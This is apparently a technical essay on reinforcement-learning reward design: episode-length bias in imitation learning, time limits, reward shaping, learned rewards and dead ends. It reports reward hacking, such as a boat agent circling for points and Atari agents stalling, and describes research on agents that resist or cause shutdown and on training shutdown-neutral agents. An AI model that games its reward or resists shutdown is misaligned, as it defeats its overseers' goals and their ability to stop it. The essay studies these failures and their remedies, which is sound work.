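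The experiments suggest that the bias alone can account for a surprising amount of an agent's score. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, and a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from any expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A researcher who looked only at that score might have credited the imitation method for it.

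Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People in virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With the positive reward formula and the usual reward of zero at the end of an episode, the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrators. It learned quickly when the reward for endings was learned instead.

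### Testing for the bias

One task isn't enough to detect this bias, because a method biased towards long episodes will do well wherever long episodes are good. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for imitation and reward learning, therefore uses a pair of tests. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. The true reward per step is +1 in one test and −1 in the other.

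They ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL on both tests, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert when the reward was +1 and did worse than random when it was −1, while the third did the opposite. Someone comparing GAIL with another method could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which implementation they used.

The pair also exposed a flaw in a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The implementation compared only clips of equal length and ignored whether they led to an early ending. Every clip had the same true reward, so the method could learn nothing from the comparisons, and the agent's reward stayed at whatever its random starting values gave. Some runs matched the expert, while others did no better than chance.

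### Several ways for an episode to end

A learned reward for endings works if all endings are alike, but in the corridor an episode can end at either the depot or the exit. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) object in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that Kostrikov and colleagues' fix sends every ending to the same marked state with the same learned reward. If much of the expert's return comes from that state, an agent can collect that part of the return by ending the episode in any way.

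Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. One had a goal and no other ending. In another, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. A third required the agent to open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode regardless. In the last, touching lava ended the episode. These are the shares of test runs in which agents succeeded:

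| Reward during training | Goal only | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D, always negative | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for endings | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

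An agent given a constant penalty solved the task without demonstrations when there was only one ending. With four doors, an agent using the learned reward for endings did about as well as one that opened a door at random.

Jena and colleagues recommend the formula in the last row. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator that gives R for every expert action and 0 for every other action. An agent one step from the goal can take R and finish, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever and collect γR + γ³R + …, which equals γR/(1 − γ²). Alternating earns more than finishing when γ is above 0.618. If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, alternating always earns less than finishing.

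I would not take this as settling the matter in favour of the two-signed formula.

Jena and colleagues used only three random seeds, reimplemented Kostrikov and colleagues' method with a different learning algorithm, and tested only tasks with something to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues reported early quitting under this formula in tasks where the agent has to keep going. The argument from a perfect discriminator compares the expert's path with near-copies of it, but a beginner that earns −R on most steps still gains by ending the episode.

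### Why a time limit is not an ending

Under the always-positive reward formula, Jena and colleagues' agents ran until the time limit in every environment. Most training runs have such a limit so that the learner can start again somewhere else, but it can reintroduce the hidden value of zero assigned to everything after an episode ends.

Many learning algorithms use the Bellman equation to estimate a state's value as the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. When the task really ends, the second term is zero. If a time limit interrupts an endless task, the algorithm should keep the second term, because the task would have continued. A program that sets the term to zero in both cases makes the agent learn that the task sometimes ends for no visible reason.

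Recording a training restart as an ending can cause a large error in the learned value. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for staying where it is, with γ = 0.99, so the true value of its state is 100. If training restarts every ten steps and the program records each restart as an ending, one visit in ten appears to be followed by no further reward. The learned value V then satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 9.2. With a reward of −1 per step, the learned value is about −9.2 instead of −100, so a robot that could end these penalties by taking a single penalty of 15 would wrongly learn to stay put.

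Pardo and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should keep the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. If the limit is part of the task, such as the set end of a delivery shift, the algorithm should set that value to zero, and the agent's state should include the time remaining, as with any fixed horizon.

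### Rewarding neutrality about episode length

The fixes above try to make the agent prefer the right ending. Thornley and colleagues instead want an agent with no preference about when its episode ends, because they worry about future systems that resist shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an earlier theorem by Elliott Thornley in which stalling and quitting follow from an agent's preferences, without any mention of rewards. Suppose an agent can raise or lower the chance that someone presses its shutdown button, and cares only about what happens as a result. Under some fairly standard conditions on its preferences, the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get while running, and will cause it if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

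Thornley and colleagues try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its conditions, that the agent can rank every pair of options. They propose *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), under which the agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. They define preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between the two at random.

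Suppose an agent prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one coin, but has no preference between a long run with three coins and either short run. No single score for each run can produce these preferences, because the long run's score would have to equal the scores of both short runs, which differ.

To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, for *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*. The agent plays a series of short episodes that look identical to it. In the i-th episode, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

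λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen an episode of this length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the largest discounted total of coins available at the chosen length, removes the advantage that longer episodes would otherwise have. The power of λ shrinks the reward for a length that the agent has used often.

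In a series of two episodes with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything available earns 1 in the first episode. In the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. Always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.95 in total, while tossing a fair coin each time earns slightly over 2 on average. Deliberately switching would earn 2.05, but the agent can't do that because it can't tell which episode it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one episode, every optimal policy chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible at the chosen length.

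The DReST experiments used grid worlds with coins and a button that delays the end of the episode. In the main example, episodes last four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the most valuable coin within reach is worth 2 in the short episode and 3 in the long one. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and went for the best coin either way. Randomness in the choice of episode length, measured here from 0 to 1, averaged 0.99 for DReST agents and 0.20 for ordinary agents. DReST agents collected an average share of 0.90 of the coin value available at their chosen length, and ordinary agents collected 0.94.

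The designer doesn't need to know m exactly. In a separate test without the division by m, one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin whose value the researchers varied. The randomness score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between trajectory lengths in training need not resist shutdown at random in use, because agents in the real world rarely choose directly between lengths. They instead choose between gambles that give each length some probability, and shifting those probabilities usually requires giving something up. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent ignore these probabilities when it compares gambles, so it won't give anything up to shift them. The argument that such an agent will allow shutdown also assumes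 that resisting always requires a sacrifice, so it gives no protection where resisting requires none.

A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), used neural networks instead of lookup tables. On grid worlds not seen in training, DReST agents collected 74% of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents trained with the same two algorithms. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so DReST's advantage came from generalizing better to new ones.

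The researchers also fine-tuned four language models on written choices between shutdown times, then asked them kinds of questions that were absent from the training. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown with work that scores 9. It can use effort to shift the chances to 25% and 75%, but its work will then score only 1 or 7. Shifting the chances raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score for both early and late shutdown, so a neutral agent should refuse. Models chose to shift the chances 5 to 20 percentage points less often after DReST training than after ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points less often when the gain from doing so was small.

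Those figures come from a correction of 7 October 2026 to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier language-model results, so they reran the experiments with larger models and random ordering. The effect remained, but it is that models less often chose to pay in a written scenario, and none of them faced an actual shutdown.

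Researchers also disagree about how much neutrality reduces performance. Thornley and colleagues call the reduction small in their grid worlds, because DReST agents learn to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary ones. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that whether they are worthwhile depends on how much future systems would resist shutdown. The grid world partly supports his argument. An ordinary agent gets the coin worth 3 nearly every time, while a DReST agent gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the episode length it chose.

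The method also needs the end of the episode to be separate from the end of the task. In the corridor they coincide. Leaving by the exit takes one step and a delivery takes at least four, so a robot with no preference between episode lengths would sometimes deliver the parcel and sometimes walk straight out. To use the method there, the designer would have to let the episode continue after the delivery until somebody switched the robot off.

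## How can a reward meant to lead to a goal make the goal not worth reaching?

An agent rewarded only at a distant goal has nothing to learn from until it first gets there, which can take a very long time by trial and error. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*. If the agent can collect these smaller rewards repeatedly, it may earn more by going in circles than by reaching the goal. A positive reward on every step also makes an agent stall, but the agents below earn nothing just for continuing. They earn rewards by repeating something that would have helped if done once.

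### A loop on the racecourse

Suppose an agent can finish a race after 20 steps for a reward of 10, or circle round a target that gives 1 every 4 steps. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth

10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2

and circling for ever is worth

γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁴) ≈ 24.4

so the best policy never finishes. Circling for a while and then finishing doesn't beat circling for ever. If each lap brings the agent back to where it started, any such plan is worth a weighted average of 24.4 and 8.2, and every extra lap moves the average towards 24.4.

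A bigger prize for finishing can reverse the comparison, but how big it must be depends on the discount factor.

| γ | Finish for 10 | Circle for ever | Prize above which finishing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 60.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.58 | 4.39 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 0.999 | 9.80 | 249.4 | 254.4 |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.8 reduces the value of circling endlessly to 0.69, but it reduces the value of finishing by a larger factor, because the finish is 20 steps away and the first target is only 4. Circling is worth three times as much as finishing at γ = 0.99 and six times as much at γ = 0.8.

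For any discount factor γ, the prize must exceed 1/(γ¹⁶(1 − γ⁴)). This threshold is lowest at γ ≈ 0.946, where it is about 12.2, so a prize of 10 is never enough. As γ approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit.

The designer could instead reward the agent only the first time it hits the target. The agent would then take one lap to collect that reward and go on to finish, for a total of 8.8. The state would have to record whether the agent has already hit the target, because the reward would depend on it.

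### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

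Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of states where each step gives −1 and the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent can then pace back and forth for a net gain of 1 every two steps, and without discounting the total eventually exceeds any reward for reaching the goal. The same bonus would make pacing worth more than delivering for the delivery robot. Four steps from the depot, at γ = 0.99, delivering would be worth 17.6 and pacing for ever 50.8.

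The other well-known case used a ready-made reward, a game's own score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn no points directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

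*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of reward hacking, separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The boat example could count as either, because OpenAI could have changed what the agent was rewarded for or stopped the targets from reappearing.

### Paying for the change in position

The bicycle's reward paid for approaching the goal and charged nothing for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack a particular form, and showed that this form is always safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

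F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, this is simply the rise or fall in potential. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states along a run. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on. After T steps only two terms remain:

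γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

On the racecourse, the designer could replace the target rewards with a potential that is zero at the start, rises towards the finish and returns to zero once the race is over. Finishing is then still worth 8.2, and circling forever is worth 0.

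Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps in a loop can earn shaping reward, correcting the common claim that a loop earns none. For example, suppose the agent's state has potential −4, the goal has potential 0 and γ = 0.99. Waiting earns 0.99 × (−4) + 4 = 0.04 on every step. Over an endless wait, these rewards add up to a discounted total of 4, but the agent collects the same total if it goes straight to the goal, so waiting earns it no extra shaping reward.

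### Choosing a potential

An ideal potential for each state is its best achievable value. For the delivery robot, these values without discounting were 6 at the start and then 7, 8 and 9 as it neared the depot. With these as potentials, and 0 at both ends of the corridor, every step towards the depot gives a total reward of 0. For instance, the step from 7 to 8 gives −1 + 8 − 7 = 0. Waiting gives −1 and leaving by the exit gives −1 + 0 − 6 = −7, so the robot can immediately tell a good move from a bad one.

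A designer who knew these values would not need to train anything, so in practice the potential is a guess. Klassen describes a grid-world experiment by Ng and colleagues in which a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. They roughly estimated the number of steps still needed as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that estimate as the potential.

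A bad potential can slow learning, though it can't change which policy is best. Even an ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When they set its initial estimates of every action's value to 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of zero, it learned quickly.

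The initial estimates matter because of an equivalence that Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several standard learning algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Potential-based shaping is in effect an initial guess about which states are promising, which experience then overrides.

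Designers sometimes revise the potential during training. Bahrpeyma reports Devlin and Kudenko's result that the terms still cancel if the program uses the potential of s at the time the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ at the time the agent arrives. The proof no longer applies if the program stores old moves and later updates only one of the two potentials.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward for moves between states can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something further about the environment. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) reach a similarly strict result about stand-in rewards in general. They call a stand-in "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. They show that, over all policies, including random ones, a stand-in that doesn't rank policies exactly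 as the true reward does can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

### What happens to the potential at the end

In a run that ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this term depends on the last state the agent visits, and therefore on the policy. In effect, the agent gets a final reward based on where it stops.

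Suppose the delivery robot starts four steps from the depot, and the potential rises from 5 at the start to 10, 15 and 20 as it approaches. There is no discount, and the time limit is ten steps. The designer sets the depot's potential to 0 but forgets to do the same when time runs out. Delivering then returns 6 − 5 = 1, while walking up to the depot and waiting one step away until time runs out returns −10 + 20 − 5 = 5, so the robot does better by not delivering.

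The remedy is to count the potential as zero wherever a run ends. Waiting beside the depot then returns −15, and delivering still returns 1. Müller and Kudenko apply this rule both to true endings and to runs cut off by a time limit, which is right if the learner counts nothing after the cut-off. When a time limit exists only for training, the learner usually keeps the estimated value of the last state. It should then keep the potential too, because that estimate already has the potential subtracted.

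With the final potential set to zero, the step into the depot now gives −1 + 10 − 20 = −11, so an inexperienced learner may avoid the depot. For a learner whose estimates start at zero, Müller and Kudenko recommend keeping every potential below the reward for entering the goal.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also removes credit for near misses. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal gives a reward, all runs from the same start that fail to reach it end up with the same return. In the hope of faster learning, its method keeps non-zero potentials at the end and gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

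The same rule leads to the earlier repair for a constant c added to every reward. Müller and Kudenko show that adding c is equivalent to giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ). If the final potential is zero, the step that ends the run gives an extra reward of c/(1 − γ), which equals the discounted total from receiving c on that step and every step after it, forever.

### Why shaping can't repair the boat

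Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies even if the ranking is wrong. If the target rewards on the racecourse are the task's own rewards, as they were in CoastRunners, a potential that rises towards the finish adds the same amount to the return from circling (24.4) and the return from finishing (8.2). The agent may learn more about the finish early in training, but its best policy is still to circle.

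Similarly, the robot that starts 12 steps from the depot, with a reward of −1 per step and 10 on arrival, still does best to leave by the exit. Müller and Kudenko argue more generally that the incentive to end at the goal has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it. Potential-based shaping would have helped with the bicycle only because reaching the goal was already worth something and the reward for riding towards it was added to that.

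### When the reward comes from human feedback

One of the remedies OpenAI suggested for the boat was to have people evaluate its episodes. A common way to do this is to show people pairs of short clips, ask which is better, and have a program find the rewards that best explain their choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that this can bring the loops back.

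The program assumes that people judge each clip by adding up the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues think that people also consider where the clip leaves the agent. Someone who watches the delivery robot stop one step from the depot may rate the clip highly because a delivery now looks certain. The program then learns to treat standing beside the depot as good in itself, rather than as a means to delivery.

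They prove that a learned reward can reflect only the value of a state, not its immediate reward. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state, and their choices depend on the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The immediate reward is that of the starting state, so it is the same for both moves and cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two next states. With unlimited data that links all the states, the learned reward of each state equals its value plus a constant. If people compare longer clips instead of single moves, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

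The main example has three states, and a policy's score is its average reward per step. In a common state the agent receives 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to a halfway state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

With ε = 1/98 and M = 100, a full round lasts 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state, and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 at the halfway state. Under this reward, going round averages 1.05 per step, while staying at the halfway state averages 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there, and its true average will be −1, the lowest any policy can get.

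The error is easy to make because an agent at the halfway state is almost certain to get the big reward. Relative to the common state, the halfway state has a value of 97 and the goal has a value of 99. If the learned reward mixes the true reward with these values, the agent gets stuck once value makes up about 2.1% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

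The theorem covers only this three-state problem. According to the paper, real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, but similar trouble is likely wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states and can easily stay in promising states that earn little. Many tasks fit that description, including any in which success ends the episode.

The best evidence from trained agents comes from Ibarz and colleagues' (2018) experiments with learned rewards in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different error, a learned reward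 for almost catching the suspect.

They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer periods. If the learned reward is high for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the next version might get stuck at a later stage of the treatment.

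A state's value makes an ideal potential but a bad reward, because shaping rewards a change in value, while these learned rewards give the value itself on every step. A robot waiting beside the depot would collect 9 per step if the corridor's values of 6, 7, 8 and 9 were used as rewards, but −1 if they were used as potentials.

One might therefore ask people how much worse an action is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite a finding by Ho and colleagues (2015) that people's feedback often reflects this comparison already. In the corridor, the answers would be the shaped rewards above, 0 for a step towards the depot and −1 for waiting. Knox and colleagues (2024) note that using these differences as the reward preserves the optimal policies, but the differences have to be accurate. Agents they trained on learned approximations did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

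## What should an agent do when the goal may be unreachable?

So far the corridor robot could always reach the depot if it kept walking. In many real tasks, the agent may lose any chance of reaching its goal. A robot crossing a building may fall down a staircase, and a rover on Mars may get stuck for good. A *dead end* is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. When a task has dead ends, the designer has to decide how much a failure matters compared with the effort of avoiding it.

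### The stochastic shortest path problem

The *stochastic shortest path problem* is the standard model for planning towards a goal when actions can go wrong. It is a Markov decision process with costs instead of rewards and a set of goal states, and the episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, without discounting.

The model assumes that at least one policy is *proper*, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. It also assumes that an improper policy has infinite expected cost from any state where it might miss the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) states both assumptions and then relaxes them. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) puts the second more plainly, as a requirement that every cycle that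 does not lead to the goal have a positive cost.

The corridor with only a step penalty violates the second assumption, because the exit is a dead end that costs only 1. Free waiting also violates it, because the robot can then stand still forever at a total cost of 0.

Negative costs can make matters worse. In an example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 1.1. Another incurs a cost of −1 at the start and reaches the goal with probability 0.05, for an expected cost of −0.9. Both expected costs are finite because the dead end costs nothing, so minimizing expected cost selects the second policy.

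### When every policy has infinite cost

A designer can satisfy the second assumption by penalizing the agent for every step it spends in a dead end. This works well if the agent can avoid dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues show that an optimal policy still exists when some policy reaches the goal with certainty from a known starting state, even if the goal is unreachable from other states.

Value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, never converges when used to compute that policy, because its cost estimates for the dead ends keep rising. Search methods that begin at the starting state with underestimates of every cost do better, because they drop the routes to dead ends as the estimates for those dead ends rise. Some of these methods need a small change to make them stop.

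Expected total cost fails to separate good policies from bad ones when dead ends are unavoidable. Suppose the only way to the depot passes a staircase, and the robot falls down it with probability 0.1 and then incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. The expected cost of trying to deliver is infinite, because a 10% chance of an infinite cost contributes an infinite amount to the expectation. Waiting forever and driving straight down the stairs also have infinite expected cost. A policy that delivers nine times out of ten therefore ties with policies that never deliver.

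A planner may run into this without warning, because checking that a problem has no dead ends can be hard in itself.

### A price for giving up

Kolobov and colleagues offer two approaches, depending on whether failure carries a finite penalty. They illustrate the finite case with a concert in another city. A ticket-holder who remembers the concert only on the day can hire a business jet, which is very expensive but almost sure to arrive on time, or take a cheap airline and risk missing the connection. Missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice.

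The obvious way to model this is to charge a fixed penalty D when the agent enters a dead end, and then stop. But the planner doesn't know in advance which states are dead ends, and the penalty can produce a strange ranking. Suppose a state has only one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost from that state is

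ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

so a state with some hope costs more than a dead end. With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01. Kolobov and colleagues point out that a larger penalty is no general cure, because one can build such a state for any D. Within one fixed problem it does help. If the action still costs 1.01, any D above 101 makes the hopeful state cheaper than the dead end.

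Their repair is to let the agent give up anywhere, at price D. No state can then cost more than D, and the Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ] }

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the cost of action a, and J is 0 at the goal. The inner minimum is the cost of the best action, and the outer one compares it with giving up. The planner no longer has to identify the dead ends beforehand, because giving up turns out to be the cheapest thing to do there.

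Formally, giving up is an extra action that costs D and moves the agent to a goal state with certainty. Every state then has a sure way to reach a goal, so the problem is again an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem that existing algorithms can solve. The drawback is that quitting now counts as a way of reaching the goal.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p and has an average cost of c, the expected total cost of trying, including the penalty D on failure, is c + (1 − p)D. This is less than D, the cost of not trying, only if c is less than pD. Suppose the robot at the staircase risks the fall on the first of its four steps. That step has a cost of 1, and with probability 0.9 the robot goes on to take the other three, which add 3, so c is 3.7. It should try only if D is above 3.7/0.9, or about 4.1.

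In these terms, the corridor's exit had a penalty D of 11, because a robot that took it lost 1 for the step and missed the reward of 10 for delivering. A designer who rewards a language model for reporting that a task is impossible similarly sets how much the model loses by giving up instead of completing the task.

A price that is too low favours a gamble over a sure thing. Kolobov and colleagues' example has a certain route to the goal that costs 3, and a coin-flip route that costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. With D = 4, the coin flip costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the certain route. Other values of D give a clear winner:

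| Penalty D | Give up at once | Coin flip | Certain route | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Give up |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Coin flip |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Coin flip or certain route |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Certain route |

At D = 4, an algorithm may return either route, and one of them fails half the time. The probability of success affects the objective only through expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues warn that when D is too low, policies that tie for best can differ in their probability of success, which can be arbitrarily small.

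### When no price is high enough

Some failures are so bad that people will not assign them a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. If D is infinite and dead ends are unavoidable, every policy again has infinite expected cost, so they replace the single objective with two in strict order. The agent first maximises the probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that achieve the maximum, it then chooses the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs.

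The first stage finds P*(s), the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

P*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′)

The second stage keeps only the actions that achieve this maximum, removes the dead ends, and replaces each transition probability with

p(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′) / P*(s)

which is the probability of the move given that the run eventually succeeds. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where success is certain and one where it has probability 0.5. The overall chance of success is 0.75. Among successful runs, two thirds go through the first state and one third through the second. The new problem has no dead ends, so ordinary methods can find its cheapest policy.

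The second stage also prevents endless postponement. If the best chance of success from a state is 0.95, waiting there leaves it at 0.95, so the first stage alone cannot distinguish waiting from acting. Teichteil-Königsbuch, who independently proposed the same two-stage criterion, proves that minimising cost breaks this tie if every step before the goal has a positive cost, because a policy that waits for ever then has infinite cost.

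Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that, above some finite threshold for D, the penalty and the two-stage rule have exactly the same best policies. In the table, the threshold is 4. They sketch a proof based on the fact that, as D grows, any policy with less than the highest chance of success eventually has a higher cost than one with the highest chance.

This settles the probability of success but not the cost. The two-stage rule averages cost over successful runs only, while the penalty model also counts the cost of failed runs. Suppose two routes each depend on a coin flip and succeed half the time. On the first, the flip costs 1 and reaching the goal after a win costs another 10. On the second, getting to the flip costs 9, the flip costs 1, and a win leads directly to the goal. Successful runs cost 11 on the first route and 10 on the second, so the two-stage rule selects the second.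 With a penalty of D for failure, the expected costs are 6 + D/2 and 10 + D/2, so the penalty model selects the first however large D is.

The theorem is therefore too strong as stated. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove a narrower version in *GUBS*. If D is large enough, the optimal policy has the highest possible probability of success. If success can be certain, it is also the lowest-cost policy that guarantees success.

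*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) gives another criterion, *minimum cost given maximum probability*. It keeps the first stage, but in the second it counts the costs of every run until the agent reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. In the coin-flip example, the two routes then cost 6 and 10, so this criterion selects the first, as the large penalty does. Whether to count the costs of failed runs depends on the task. A delivery company, for example, has reason to count them because it pays for the electricity its robots use on failed trips too.

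Kolobov and colleagues compared the penalty with the two-stage rule on 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. They chose a penalty of D = 500 by looking at the problems, and on every problem this penalty gave a policy that was also best under the two-stage rule. Solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster.

Raising D to 500 million changed the speed by a factor of at most 1.5. A large D can slow down an algorithm that starts its estimates at zero. If a dead end's only actions cost 1 and lead back to it, the algorithm needs D updates to reach the right value. The program avoided most of this work by using rules of thumb that recognised most dead ends and set their cost to D immediately. When the researchers switched these rules off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

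The two-stage method was slowest, relative to the penalty method, on problems with no dead ends or only avoidable ones. It starts by assuming that success is certain from every state not identified as a dead end. Even when that assumption is correct, the algorithm must examine a very large part of the problem to confirm it. Ordinary shortest-path methods are faster partly because they assume, without checking, that a sure route exists.

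Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, though they say that a sufficient value is usually easy to guess.

### Discounting as a substitute

With a discount factor γ below 1, the total penalty for staying in a dead end forever is finite. If each step incurs a penalty of 1, the total is 100 at γ = 0.99. Choosing γ therefore sets the penalty for failure, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way.

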